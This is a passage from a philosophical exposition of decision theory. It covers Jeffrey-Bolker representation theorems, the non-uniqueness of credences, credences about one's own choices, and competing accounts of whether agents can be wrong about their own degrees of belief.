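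Some of the acts Savage's theory requires are logically possible but could not happen. Broome (1990), in *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a gamble that produces fine weather tomorrow if a coin lands heads. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives another, in which a coin flip determines whether there is a nuclear attack. Jeffrey's agent combines propositions only with "and", "or" and "not". When she considers "A or B", A and B keep the relative probabilities she already gives them, so she does not have to consider gambles in which a coin determines the weather.

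Savage's theorem also leaves out many of the agent's credences. Elliott (2017), in *Probabilism, Representation Theorems, and Whether Deliberation Crowds Out Prediction*, points out that it supplies credences only for sets of states. Each state has to leave open which act the agent will choose, so no set of states amounts to "I book the hall" or to anything else that depends partly on her choices. Elliott is confident of eating dinner tomorrow, but if that depends on what Elliott does, the theorem gives it no probability.

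Propositions about the agent's own preferences are awkward for a similar reason. Savage interprets "she prefers the garden to the hall" as roughly "if she had to decide between just these two, she would decide on the garden". A state that included that preference would settle what she does when she faces exactly that decision, which Savage's states aren't allowed to do.

Jeffrey's approach has a drawback of its own, which appears in a problem that Broome takes from David Lewis. You and your twin each choose to act nicely or nastily, without communicating. If both of you are nice, you get 5, and if both are nasty, you get 1. If only you are nasty, you get 7, and if only you are nice, you get 0. You think so alike that, whatever you do, you are 90% confident that your twin will do the same. Acting nicely then has a desirability of 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, and acting nastily has a desirability of 0.9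 × 1 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6, so Jeffrey's approach ranks acting nicely higher. But your choice doesn't influence your twin's, and you get more by being nasty whichever your twin chooses. If you follow Savage and treat your twin's choice as a state with a fixed probability, you will be nasty.

Broome thinks most people would agree with Savage about what to do here, and concludes that Jeffrey's theory is better as an account of how good things are than of how to decide. It would be good news to learn that you were going to be nice. The representation theorem still holds on this reading, because it needs only a ranking of propositions. But the ranking is harder to observe. Elliott notes that Jeffrey's preferences rank what an agent wants to be true, and the agent can't choose most of the propositions she ranks. For example, an observer can watch the forecaster choose a venue but can't offer her a choice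 between rain and snow.

### Bolker's axioms

Bolker's theorem requires the propositions to form a complete, atomless Boolean algebra. Being a Boolean algebra means that if A and B are among the propositions, so are "not A" and "A or B". Completeness means that the algebra also contains the disjunction of any collection of incompatible propositions in it, however large. Atomlessness means that any proposition that could be true can be divided into more specific ones. Broome illustrates this with Savage's example of a refreshing swim with friends. Savage counts the swim as a final outcome, but the swimmer might or might not get cramp, and a swimmer with cramp might or might not drown. However specific a proposition in Bolker's algebra is, its value still depends on further probabilities.

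The agent ranks every proposition except the contradiction, and her ranking must satisfy four axioms:

1. *Ordering.* She can compare any two propositions, and her preferences are transitive.
2. *Averaging.* If A and B are incompatible and she prefers A to B, then "A or B" comes strictly between them. If she is indifferent between A and B, she is also indifferent between either of them and "A or B".
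3. *Impartiality.* Suppose no two of A, B and C can be true together. She is indifferent between A and B but not between A and C, and she is indifferent between "A or C" and "B or C". Then she is indifferent between "A or D" and "B or D" for every D that is incompatible with both A and B.
4. *Continuity.* Suppose each proposition in an infinite sequence is implied by the one before, and X is the disjunction of them all. If X comes strictly between two other propositions in her ranking, so does every member of the sequence from some point on. The same holds when each proposition implies the one before and X is their conjunction, provided X isn't a contradiction.

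Bolker (1967) presented the resulting theorem to philosophers in *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability*. If an agent's preference ranking satisfies these conditions, there are a probability function P and a desirability function V, related by Jeffrey's formula, such that the agent weakly prefers X to Y exactly when V(X) ≥ V(Y).

The averaging axiom implies that every proposition the agent ranks has positive probability, which matters for self-knowledge. If she gave B probability 0, "A or B" would be exactly as desirable as A, but the axiom places "A or B" strictly below A whenever she prefers A to B. Bolker therefore leaves out of the algebra anything she is certain is false.

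### How preferences reveal that two propositions are equally likely

Impartiality is the least intuitive of the axioms. It makes sense once we see how it allows preferences to reveal credences without any bets.

Suppose the forecaster expects one letter tomorrow. It might contain a $100 cheque from her aunt, a $100 cheque from her uncle, or a bill, among other things. Either cheque has a desirability of 1, and the bill has a desirability of 0. Her credences are 0.3 for the aunt's cheque, 0.1 for the uncle's and 0.2 for the bill. By Jeffrey's formula, the desirability of "a cheque from my aunt or a bill" is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. For "a cheque from my uncle or a bill" it is 0.1/0.3, or about 0.33. The first is better news because a letter that fits it is more likely to be a cheque than a letter that fits the second.

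An observer who doesn't know her credences can reason in the other direction. She likes the two cheques equally but prefers "aunt or bill" to "uncle or bill", so she must think the aunt's cheque is more likely. If she were indifferent between the two disjunctions, she would have to think the cheques equally likely. Impartiality guarantees that the answer doesn't depend on the choice of the bill. A letter from a friend would work too, unless she found it exactly as desirable as the cheques.

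Repeating the test gives ratios of probabilities. If the observer can divide the aunt's cheque into three equally welcome possibilities, perhaps by when she posted it, and each is exactly as likely as the uncle's cheque, then the aunt's cheque is three times as likely as the uncle's.

Broome concedes that this explanation partly assumes what the theorem is supposed to prove, because the test works only if desirability is already a probability-weighted average. He adds that the same is true of Savage's test, which checks whether the agent cares which of two events a prize depends on.

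### One ranking, many credences

The test with the letters works directly only for propositions that the agent finds equally desirable. Comparing the probability of something she hopes for with that of something she dreads is harder, and here the ranking leaves some freedom. Bolker proved that if P and V represent a ranking, then P′ and V′ represent the same ranking exactly when there are numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* such that, for every X in the ranking,

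P′(X) = P(X)(*c*V(X) + *d*)

V′(X) = (*a*V(X) + *b*)/(*c*V(X) + *d*)

They must satisfy three side conditions:

- *ad* − *bc* > 0, which keeps the ranking from being reversed.
- *c*V(T) + *d* = 1, where T is a tautology, which gives the tautology probability 1.
- *c*V(X) + *d* > 0 for every X in the ranking, which keeps every probability positive.

Suppose a farmer wants rain and thinks it has a 50% chance. Setting *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = 0.5 and *d* = 1 gives her a second pair of functions.

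| | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | 0.5 | 1 | 0.75 | 2/3 |
| No rain | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |
| Rain or no rain | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Both pairs rank rain first, the tautology second and no rain last. The first pair describes a farmer who thinks rain is as likely as not and would be as pleased by rain as disappointed by a dry day. In the second, she expects rain and would be three times as disappointed by a dry day as pleased by rain. This two-cell case illustrates the formula but doesn't satisfy Bolker's axioms, because its algebra has atoms. Rain, for example, can't be divided into light rain and heavy rain. In a full model, the same rescaling would also apply to all the finer possibilities.

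The farmer's ranking therefore doesn't settle whether she thinks rain is more likely than not. Steele and Stefánsson (2020), in *Notes to Decision Theory*, give the general reason. In a domain like Bolker's, any two different probability functions order at least one pair of propositions differently by likelihood. So when a preference ranking fits more than one probability function, as Bolker's theorem allows, it leaves open some of the agent's comparative confidence as well as her numerical probabilities.

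Some credences are still the same on every representation of the agent's preferences. If she finds X as desirable as a tautology, the second side condition makes the multiplier for X equal to 1, so P′(X) = P(X). For example, if she doesn't care whether it rains, her credence in rain is fixed. The ratio between the probabilities of two equally desirable propositions is also fixed, since both have the same multiplier.

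How much her credence in rain can vary depends on the rest of her ranking. Suppose the farmer also ranks things much better and much worse than rain and drought, with desirabilities from −5 to 5. The third side condition then limits *c* to values between −0.2 and 0.2, so her credence in rain must lie between 0.4 and 0.6. A wider range of desirabilities would narrow both ranges further.

### What would fix the credences

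If the farmer's desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, the only permissible value of *c* is 0. Her credences are then unique, and her desirabilities are fixed except for the choice of a zero point and a unit, as temperatures are.

Other decision theories usually forbid unbounded utilities because of the St Petersburg paradox, in which a gamble offers prizes of ever greater utility, with probabilities chosen so that its expected utility is infinite. Jeffrey's agent can't construct that gamble because she can't choose the probabilities of the prizes.

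It is hard to say what unbounded preferences would be like. Broome points out that they needn't involve anything extremely good or bad, because a desirability scale that approaches an upper limit without reaching it can be stretched until it has no limit, without changing the ranking. Preferences determine a unique set of credences only if the scale is unbounded in both directions. Jeffrey found a condition on preferences that is necessary and sufficient for this, but Broome calls it "intuitively opaque", and an agent could hardly tell by reflection whether she met it.

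In *The Foundations of Causal Decision Theory* (1999), James Joyce solved this by adding comparative confidence to the theory as a second ordering alongside preference, which meant giving up on deriving belief from preference alone. In the two-cell case, if the farmer judges rain as likely as no rain, then 0.5(1 + *c*) must equal 0.5(1 − *c*), so *c* = 0 and only the first pair of functions fits. If her preference ranking satisfies Bolker's axioms, one such judgement, between two propositions she doesn't find equally desirable, is enough to choose one probability function. Her other comparisons must then agree with that function.

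Richard Bradley took another approach in a 2007 theorem, which Elliott cites for its unique credences and utilities. In it, the agent also ranks conditional prospects, such as "if it rains, the party is in the hall". These serve some of the same purposes as Savage's acts, because they let the agent consider what happens under each condition separately.

Bradley also relaxes the demand that she be able to compare everything. In *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2015), he accepts the standard theory for agents who have reached a judgement about everything relevant to the decision and thought through its implications, a state he calls "opinionated equilibrium". Few people are ever in that state. For everyone else, he asks that their preferences be coherently extendable, meaning that the missing comparisons can be filled in without breaking the axioms. Suppose the forecaster prefers a dry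 garden party to the hall, and the hall to a wet garden party, but has not formed a preference between the garden and the hall when she doesn't know the weather. She can fill that gap either way, so her preferences are coherently extendable.

A set of pairs of credence and desirability functions can represent such an agent, just as sets of probability functions represented agents with incomplete comparisons. Two pairs can differ because they represent different ways of completing her preferences, or because they are rescalings that represent the same complete ranking, like the farmer's two pairs. Making up her mind about what she prefers would reduce the number of pairs only in the first case.

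### Ranking one's own credences and preferences

Bolker's axioms don't restrict what the propositions are about, and *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* lets an agent rank propositions about the credences she will have at a given time. However, the algebra cannot contain a separate proposition for every exact value her credence might take. Every proposition in the ranking has a positive probability, and at most ten incompatible propositions can have a probability of 0.1 or more, at most a hundred can have 0.01 or more, and so on. The algebra can therefore contain only countably many incompatible propositions, while there are uncountably many exact values. It can still contain propositions about ranges of values, such as "my credence in rain is between 0.59 and 0.61".

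Suppose the forecaster has booked the garden, so that a dry day is worth 10 and a wet one 0. She is sure that her credence in rain is either about 0.6 or about 0.8, but she is not sure which. Her preferences fit the following credences.

| | Rain | Dry |
|---|---|---|
| My credence in rain is about 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| My credence in rain is about 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

By Jeffrey's formula, "my credence in rain is about 0.6" has a desirability of 5, and "my credence in rain is about 0.8" has a desirability of about 3.3. The agent hopes that her credence is the lower of the two, because she treats her confidence as evidence about the weather. Her credences for rain in the table add up to 0.6, so the top row is true, but she gives it a credence of only 0.4. Her numbers satisfy Jeffrey's formula, and dividing the four cells more finely, as Bolker's theorem requires, would not correct her mistake.

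Like Scott's condition, Bolker's axioms don't assume introspection, because none of them connects the agent's credence in "my credence in rain is about 0.6" with her credence in rain. The theorem doesn't supply introspection either. A theorist who knew the agent's whole preference ranking could work out which functions fit it, but the agent may never have done so herself.

Bolker's uniqueness result also leaves the forecaster's credence in rain open. With *a* = 1, *b* = 0, *c* = −1/12 and *d* = 4/3, her credence rises from 0.6 to 0.8, and the desirability of a dry day rises from 10 to 20. This rescaling is permissible as long as nothing in her ranking has a desirability of 16 or more on the original scale. So her preferences fit a 60% credence in rain as well as they fit an 80% credence with a dry party valued twice as much. The top row of the table is true if her credence is 60%, and the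 bottom row is true if it is 80%. Something other than this ranking, such as Joyce's comparisons, has to fix her credence before we can say which of her opinions about it is mistaken.

Propositions about preferences don't have this problem, because the agent's preferences are the same in every representation of a ranking. Jeffrey discussed such propositions in "Preference among Preferences" (1974), following work by the philosopher Harry Frankfurt. He treated "I prefer A to B" as a sentence that can itself appear on either side of another preference. For example, an unwilling smoker prefers smoking to abstaining but would prefer to have the opposite preference. The following numbers describe such a smoker.

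| | I smoke | I abstain |
|---|---|---|
| I prefer smoking | credence 0.5, desirability 4 | credence 0.3, desirability 0 |
| I prefer abstaining | credence 0.1, desirability 4 | credence 0.1, desirability 10 |

Smoking has desirability 4 and abstaining has desirability 2.5, so she prefers to smoke. But "I prefer smoking" has desirability 2.5 and "I prefer abstaining" has desirability 7, so she wishes she preferred abstaining, mainly because abstaining would then be pleasant.

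She also gives credence 0.2 to the false proposition that she already has the preference she wishes for. In Bolker's theory, she could not have this wish without some doubt about her current preference. If she were certain that she preferred smoking, "I prefer abstaining" would have probability 0 and drop out of the ranking, so she could not prefer it to anything. An agent who satisfied Self-Transparency and was equally certain of her preferences could not rank her actual credences and preferences against any others she might have had at that moment. She could still have wishes about her future credences and preferences, as long as she was unsure what they would be.

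What the smoker wishes for depends on how we interpret "preferring a preference". In *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing*, it means preferring to behave as if one had that preference. She then gets her wish by abstaining, even if she craves a cigarette the whole time. In the table above, abstaining alone doesn't fulfil her wish, because abstaining while she still prefers to smoke is the worst of the four possibilities.

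### Credences about one's own acts

Jeffrey's theory gives the forecaster a credence in "I book the hall" while she is deciding whether to book it. Wolfgang Spohn and Isaac Levi object to assigning credences to acts one is still deliberating about. Spohn, quoted by Elliott, says that "probably anyone will find it absurd" to assign them to things under one's own control. In *Deliberation Does Crowd Out Prediction*, Levi (2007) concludes that the objection makes Jeffrey's theory unacceptable as a logic of decision, because the theory assigns probabilities to all propositions.

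One of their arguments concerns bets offered to the forecaster before she has booked anything, when the garden is worth 4 and the hall 3. She would gain by buying a bet that pays half a unit of utility if she books the garden, at any price below half a unit, because she can then book the garden and collect. A bet that pays half a unit if she books the hall is worth nothing to her, because she would have to give up a whole unit to win it. Her betting rates are therefore 1 for the garden and 0 for the hall, however unsure she was of her choice. With larger prizes, the rates stop making sense. She would pay up to 9 units for a bet that pays 10 if she books the hall, and then book the hall to collect.

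Levi argues that if her betting rates on the small bets were her credences, she would be certain of booking the garden. Booking the hall would then not be a serious possibility, and so in his view not an option. Principles of rational choice are supposed to rule out some of an agent's options, but they would have nothing to rule out if only the best option remained. To avoid this, Levi holds that an agent should assign no credences to the options she is choosing between.

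Wlodek Rabinowicz replied in 2002 that an agent who has any doubt that she will go through with the act may well refuse to pay the full price for a bet on it. Levi answers that "take the bet and book the garden" is itself an option under her control, which leaves no room for such doubt. In *Deliberation Welcomes Prediction*, Hájek instead attacks the step from betting rates to credences. He is highly confident every night that he will fall asleep, but if he stood to win a million dollars for doing so, he might lie awake until five in the morning. Like this bet, bets on one's own choices change the probability of the outcome, so they are a poor measure of how confident one was beforehand.

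Hájek's reply seems decisive against this argument, since Levi says the argument depends on equating credences with betting rates. Hájek adds that even an agent who is certain of choosing rationally may not yet know which option is rational, and finding out is often the purpose of deliberating.

Spohn and Levi's other argument is that these credences are useless. To compare the garden with the hall, the forecaster needs her credence in rain given each venue, not her credence that she will book either one. Levi claims only that such a credence would be a by-product with no use, not that having it would be incoherent. A reply quoted in *Does deliberation limit prediction?* (2019) agrees that "I am likely to do this, so I should" is always bad reasoning. But an agent can avoid it by leaving the probabilities of acts out of expected utility calculations, without giving up those probabilities.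 Elliott also questions whether something that plays no role therefore doesn't exist. Savage's theory makes no use of how much the forecaster would like a dry day, apart from what she does with it, but she can still prefer one.

Jeffrey thought that an agent's credence in an act should change during deliberation and end up near 1 if she chooses it, while her credences in the consequences given each act stay the same. He used this to argue that some puzzle cases are not genuine decisions, because their descriptions leave nothing for deliberation to change. Suppose you are told that your twin will be nice with probability 0.9 if you are and 0.1 if you aren't, and also that you will be nice with probability 0.9 if your twin is. These figures can all be correct only if your probability of being nice is exactly 0.5, so the description already fixes a credence that your deliberation was supposed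 to settle.

Giving up credences about acts would also cause problems. Elliott expects to choose a drink with caffeine tomorrow, and afterwards will be confident of having done so. On Spohn and Levi's view, that credence disappears while Elliott is choosing and then comes back, though no evidence prompts either change. Other credences would have to disappear with it. Hájek imagines choosing between holidays in Italy and Iraq, and believing that his wife will be worried if and only if he goes to Iraq. If he can have no credence about whether he will go to Iraq, he can have none about whether his wife will be worried. The forecaster could not say how likely her guests are to get wet either, and Jeffrey's agent has to rank propositions of that kind.

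Elliott reports Rabinowicz's more moderate suggestion that an agent has credences about her own acts but cannot access them while deliberating. Hájek likewise notes that people can have credences without attending to or being aware of them. Jeffrey's theory is compatible with this, since the forecaster can rank "I book the hall" among other propositions without being able to say how likely she is to book it.

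## Whether a credence is a real state an agent can be wrong about

So far we have treated the 60% at which the forecaster bets as her credence, rather than the 80% she announces. Whether that is right depends on what a credence is. Constructivists think it is whatever number best represents an agent's preferences or comparisons. Dispositional realists, following Ramsey, think it is a disposition to act. Primitivists think it is a basic mental state that can't be analyzed in terms of choices, comparisons or feelings.

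### A number that summarises a pattern

For a constructivist, the pattern of the forecaster's choices determines her credence, as far as representation theorems allow, roughly as the pupils' heights determine the average height of a class. A representation theorem then both proves that suitable numbers exist and defines "credence". Cozic and Hill (2015), in *Representation theorems and the semantics of decision-theoretic concepts*, examine this use of the theorems as definitions.

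Constructivists disagree about which pattern matters. Konek explains that de Finetti and Savage reduced even comparative confidence to preference, so that thinking rain more likely than snow is roughly preferring a dollar bet on rain to a dollar bet on snow. On this view, two people with the same preferences would have the same beliefs. Joyce treats a comparison as a separate judgement that helps explain preferences, and people with identical preferences can differ in these judgements.

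On either version, the forecaster misreports her credence if the number she gives implies choices or comparisons that her ordering does not contain. Someone who is 80% confident of rain would rather have a prize depend on rain than on drawing one of 70 marked tickets from 100, but the forecaster prefers the draw. Her other choices or comparisons are the evidence against her report, and a constructivist denies that any further fact about her mind could show that the report was right.

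### The same choices from different beliefs

In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda argued that an agent's preferences do not show that her beliefs are probabilities. The same preferences fit belief functions that break the probability axioms, as long as the decision rule changes to match.

We could measure the forecaster's confidence on a scale from 1 to 10 by multiplying each probability by 9 and adding 1. The last column of the table uses a more unusual function from *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory* (Meacham and Weisberg 2011).

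| | *p* | 9*p* + 1 | 1/(1 − *p*) − 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| Dry | 0.4 | 4.6 | −1/3 |
| Rain | 0.6 | 6.4 | 1/2 |
| Certain | 1 | 10 | infinite |

On the scale from 1 to 10, the forecaster's confidence in rain and her confidence in dry weather add up to 11, although one of the two is certain to happen and certainty is 10. Her confidence levels are therefore not probabilities, even after dividing by 10. But she can still use them to choose a venue. For each act, she multiplies the utility in each state by her confidence in that state, adds the results, and then subtracts the sum of the utilities. The garden scores 6.4 × 0 + 4.6 × 10 − 10 = 36, and the hall scores 6.4 × 3 + 4.6 × 3 − 6 = 27. Their expected utilities are 4 and 3. Every act's score is nine times its expected utility, so she always chooses as an expected-utility maximiser would.

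Savage's uniqueness result does not exclude this. It shows that only one *probability function* represents her preferences by expected utility, but it does not cover other functions combined with other rules.

Zynda concluded that only the features common to all the representations are real. "She finds rain more likely than dry weather" describes the forecaster, while "she is 60% confident of rain" partly describes our choice of scale. The scale from 1 to 10 in the middle column is plausibly just a change of units, like Fahrenheit for Celsius, because it preserves relative distances. The gap between dry and rain is a fifth of the gap between impossible and certain, as it is for probabilities. But Meacham and Weisberg's function preserves only the order. If all three columns describe the same state, there is no fact about how much more confident she is of one thing than of another.

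Meacham and Weisberg think Zynda's view gives up too much. If someone can choose to win a prize either if 2 + 2 = 4 or if George W. Bush is an alien, they need no time to decide. They take longer to choose between Bush and Dick Cheney being an alien, and the natural explanation is that they are closer to equally confident in those two propositions. Zynda's view also makes it meaningless to say that one person is more confident of rain than another. Ben and Cleo are a problem for it too, because they ranked the weather alike but traded prizes on it at different rates.

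A constructivist can keep the distances by counting Ben's and Cleo's exchange rates as part of the pattern, then choosing the simplest function and decision rule that fit. On this view, 0.6 is a better description than 6.4 by convention, much as measuring in metres is a convention. The forecaster is still wrong on the other scale, because 80% corresponds to 8.2 and her choices fit 6.4.

### Representing an agent and describing one

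Meacham and Weisberg object mainly to the inference that if an agent's preferences fit certain numbers, those numbers are her credences. They imagine that Sherlock Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the credences and utilities of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences unchanged. Holmes now believes that a certain plan will endanger Irene Adler, and wants her in danger, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same numbers as before, but they no longer match his credences and utilities. They add that a cash machine can be represented as a tireless human bank teller, although it isn't one.

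In *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, Easwaran (2014) addresses the same gap by suggesting that we start instead from a probability function justified by its closeness to the truth and derive norms for preference from it.

A constructivist will say that Holmes's condition is impossible, because nothing could make those credences his if his preferences don't reflect them. But the theorem itself does not rule Holmes out, so the constructivist needs a further assumption linking preferences to belief and desire. Meacham and Weisberg argue that every version of this assumption fails.

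If the assumption is an empirical claim about people, the evidence is against it. People drive three miles further to save ten cents a gallon on petrol, and spend more on the extra fuel than they save. Many will cross town to save $10 on a $50 grocery bill, but not on a $2,295 computer. Experiments have found systematic violations of Savage's axioms, including Allais's pattern and apparent failures of transitivity. The constructivist could reply that expected utility theory is only approximately true of people, but rival theories such as cumulative prospect theory approximate their choices better. She could instead restrict the claim to hypothetical people whose preferences satisfy the axioms, but Meacham and Weisberg see no reason to assume that the theorem's numbers would describe how such people's minds work.

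If the assumption is a definition, no experiment can refute it. But then most people have no credences in the defined sense. Anyone who does have them automatically maximises expected utility, so the advice to maximise it could never correct anybody.

Some of these points have answers. Neth's theorem needs only bets on the same two prizes, so most of the experimental violations do not affect it, and it does not make the advice trivial. Konek develops accounts of credence that start from comparisons, including a new one, epistemic interpretivism, and tests them against Meacham and Weisberg's criticisms.

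Neither answer rules out the Holmes case, because the blow could have left his simple bets unchanged too. Whether that matters depends on what we want credences to do. Holmes's old numbers organise his choices perfectly, but they are wrong if credences must also explain why he is frightened for Adler, or pleased.

### What a person is disposed to do

Ramsey called the degree of a belief a causal property of it, which he expressed vaguely as "the extent to which we are prepared to act on it". A causal property can explain an agent's choices in a way that a summary of those choices cannot. In *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019), Elliott defends accounts of credence centred on preference and observes that philosophers now often dismiss them as behaviourist or anti-realist. Ramsey's version need not be either, since a disposition to act can be a real property of an agent, just as brittleness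 is a real property of a glass.

Roush adopts Ramsey's view that a credence is a disposition to act, because it explains how people can be wrong about what they believe. If a credence were the strength of a feeling, it would be hard to see how someone could have one without noticing, but a disposition is easier to miss. Many people have sincerely said "I would never do that" and then done it when circumstances changed, though their dispositions stayed the same.

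On this view, the forecaster misreports her credence if she says 80% but is disposed to risk things of value on rain only as much as 60% confidence would warrant. Her bets are evidence of that disposition, but a single bet may mislead if she gets the arithmetic of the stakes wrong or posts her odds before finishing the calculation. Roush also warns against confusing a report of how someone thinks she would bet, which can be false, with a bookmaker's announcement of odds. The announcement is an act that commits the bookmaker to accepting bets at those odds, so it can seem that she could not be wrong about them. Savage accepted that what people say they would bet can differ from their real dispositions, and regarded questions about hypothetical bets as a compromise between economy and rigour.

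Roush's main evidence that people have beliefs they are unaware of comes from implicit bias, which affects what people do even though they would sincerely deny having it. In experiments by Marianne Bertrand and colleagues, employers favoured some résumés over others that differed only in the racial association of the applicant's name. Roush takes such studies as evidence that people who deny having racist beliefs can be mistaken, since employers stand to gain or lose by whom they choose.

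The experiments are clearer evidence of biased choices than of credences that employers don't know they have. An employer might think two applicants equally competent and still prefer to work with one of them. That preference would be part of the employer's utilities, but it would lead to the same choice as a biased credence. Similarly, no dollar bet on rain could separate the forecaster's confidence from the value she puts on money in wet weather. Offering employers a prize that depends only on how well each applicant performs would give better evidence of their beliefs. The studies also compare responses across many employers, so they do not show that any particular employer misjudged their own mind.

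A further problem is that one person's dispositions can conflict. Roush describes someone who watches two glasses being filled with sugar and water and sticks a "sodium cyanide" label on one of them herself. She would bet the same amount on either glass being safe, but is reluctant to drink from the labelled one. Tamar Gendler coined the word "alief" for this kind of automatic, belief-like attitude. Roush sees no obstacle to counting aliefs as Ramseyan beliefs. If aliefs do count, this person has two different betting rates for the same proposition and is incoherent.

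Meacham and Weisberg describe a similar case differently. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would sooner leave the room than brush one off the desk. Meacham and Weisberg say that fear interferes with the effect of belief on action without changing the belief. This seems the better description when the fear has an obvious source and does not affect other decisions. But it means that a dispositional realist cannot infer credences from just any behaviour, and needs some account of which dispositions reveal belief and which reveal interference with its effects.

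### When a sincere answer expresses a judgement

The forecaster might object that when she says "the probability of rain is 80%", she is talking about the weather and has not consulted her dispositions. In *Knowledge of One's Own Credences*, Parent (2025) bases an account of self-knowledge on such statements.

Parent starts from a problem that goes back to David Hume. Suppose a person has credence 0.95 in a proposition and judges that she does, but is not certain that this judgement is correct. Parent argues that, by a standard rule of conditional probability, her credence in the proposition drops below 0.95, and doubts about that doubt can lower it further. The decline would stop if she could be certain of her first credence, and Parent describes conditions in which she has reason to be certain.

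The argument starts from a psychological law that when someone says "the probability of *p* is *n*" in a reflex-like way, she expresses her own judgement. The second step is David Lewis's Principal Principle, which requires a rational agent to set her credence in *p* equal to what she takes the objective chance of *p* to be, unless she has other relevant information. So if the speaker is rational, her credence in *p* is *n*, and hearing herself speak can give her a reason to be certain that she has that credence.

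This favours the forecaster's 80% over the 60%, at least if she said "80%" unreflectively and meant it. Roush would favour the bets. Roush imagines a parallel case in which a racketeer's wife sincerely tells a detective that her husband is just a businessman. She has never seen anything illegal and does not want to believe that anything is wrong. The detective says, "You don't really believe that, do you?", and is right.

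The two positions conflict less than they seem to. Parent's second step assumes that the speaker is rational, and a forecaster who judges the chance of rain to be 80% while being disposed to bet at 60% is not rational by the standard of the Principal Principle. Parent can therefore say that the forecaster's utterance expresses a real judgement, and Roush can say that her credence fails to match it. But the forecaster cannot use the utterance to rule out that failure. An employer with an implicit bias might instantly answer that two applicants are equally likely to do well, and to that employer the answer would sound the same as one from someone whose choices matched it. A speaker can become certain by Parent's route only if she can take for granted that her credences follow her judgements, and cases of implicit bias give people a reason to doubt that. Her answer may still be good evidence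 of her credence, especially on subjects where her past answers and choices have agreed.

### A state that no analysis captures

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek argued in 2007 that existing analyses of credence are all flawed, and that philosophers may treat it as a primitive concept. Their example is a Zen monk who is indifferent to every prize, so his preferences don't reveal how confident he is.

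A dispositional realist can answer that the monk *would* prefer the bet on rain if he came to care about the prize, much as a glass in a padded box is still brittle. But coming to care about money might also change his beliefs. The answer works only if we can say which of his present features must stay fixed in the imagined change. The natural candidate is his confidence in rain, but that is what the analysis was supposed to explain.

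Failed analyses of credence can still be useful if primitivism is true. Eriksson and Hájek hold that even a flawed analysis can have explanatory value, and betting prices remain a good measure of confidence in many cases, as a column of mercury measures temperature without being temperature. On this view, an agent misreports a credence by giving a number that does not match the state, whatever choices the agent makes. Evidence of the state can come from any of its normal causes or effects. Meacham and Weisberg say that beliefs have important connections to perception, memory and emotion as well as to preference, and they see no reason to expect one of these connections to outrank all the others. They prefer to treat credence and utility as theoretical notions drawn from everyday psychology, with details that psychologists still have to work out.

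So a primitivist can accept either of the forecaster's numbers, or neither. If the forecaster carries an umbrella and sounds surprised when the sun comes out, that is evidence for the higher figure, but it isn't conclusive. The weakness of primitivism is that it gives no rule for weighing such signs when they conflict. It also needs some account of the numbers, because calling the state basic does not explain why it should be 0.6 rather than 6.4.

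### Doubting a credence that one's own preferences fix

If a credence is a real disposition or a basic state, an agent can be unsure of it unless something guarantees her access. In *Decision Theory without Luminosity*, Isaacs and Levinstein ask whether anything does. A condition is luminous, in Timothy Williamson's term, if an agent can know that it obtains whenever it does. Isaacs and Levinstein grant that credences might be luminous if an agent's credence were simply the number she arrives at by reflecting on how confident she is. But guaranteed access would require her to be certain that her credence is *x* exactly when it is *x*, even when she is hurried or distracted. Selim Berker had defended a weaker link for feeling cold, but it holds only for someone who has done everything possible to decide whether they feel cold, so it doesn't cover snap judgements. People also can't feel the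 difference between credences of 0.523924357 and 0.523924358.

Isaacs and Levinstein lean towards realism. They think it is at least a good model of certain artificial agents, such as reinforcement-learning systems that store expected rewards, and sometimes probabilities, as explicit numbers.

Constructivism also allows this kind of doubt, though less obviously, since it seems odd for an agent's preferences to make her credence 0.6 and also make her unsure that it is 0.6. For a constructivist, "my credence in rain is above 0.55" is a claim about the whole pattern of her preferences, and she may never have surveyed that pattern or worked out which numbers fit it. People's own choices often surprise them. Isaacs and Levinstein mention dieters who think they want to lose weight more than they want a snack, and then find themselves eating another cookie.

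The doubt can also show up in the ordering, as it did when the forecaster ranked propositions about her own credence. Suppose she trades rain tickets at 60 cents, but would pay no more than 40 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if her credence in rain is above 0.55. Her preferences then give her a credence of only 0.4 in a true proposition about herself. The two prices don't conflict, because they are for bets on different things, the weather and her own credence. An observer would have to establish the second price before she could check how she trades rain tickets.

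For a constructivist, an agent can be wrong about her credence only if her preferences determine one, which Bolker's axioms alone do not ensure. If the constructivist counts only preferences the agent is consciously aware of, much less of the pattern of her preferences can be hidden from her, though she may still miscalculate the credence it implies.

The case is harder when her doubts about herself make no difference to her choices. Isaacs and Levinstein recommend a decision theory on which an agent evaluates acts using her credences conditional on her actual decision situation, even if she does not know what that situation is. If the forecaster follows it, she will pay up to a dollar for the ticket on her own credence. Suppose her doubts about her own mind have no bearing on the weather, so that she still trades rain tickets at 60 cents. A constructivist who assumes that people maximise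 ordinary expected utility will conclude that she is certain her credence is above 0.55, and so will miss her 40% doubt that it is.

Isaacs and Levinstein answer that this begs the question, because a new decision theory may need a new way of reading credences from choices. They also point out that an agent's available acts are not a representational device. If someone thinks he can choose only A or B when he can also choose C, constructivists should agree that he is ignorant of a plain fact. This second point is correct, but it doesn't address ignorance of credences.

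To support the new way of reading, they prove a representation theorem adapted from Joyce's. At each possible world, the agent has a preference ranking and a comparative confidence ranking. Every proposition incompatible with her actual decision situation must be null in her preference ranking, which in effect gives it probability zero, but some of these propositions can still be live possibilities in her confidence ranking. The two rankings must agree only after the confidence ranking is conditioned on her actual decision situation. With further axioms, the two rankings determine a unique probability function and a utility function with a fixed scale.

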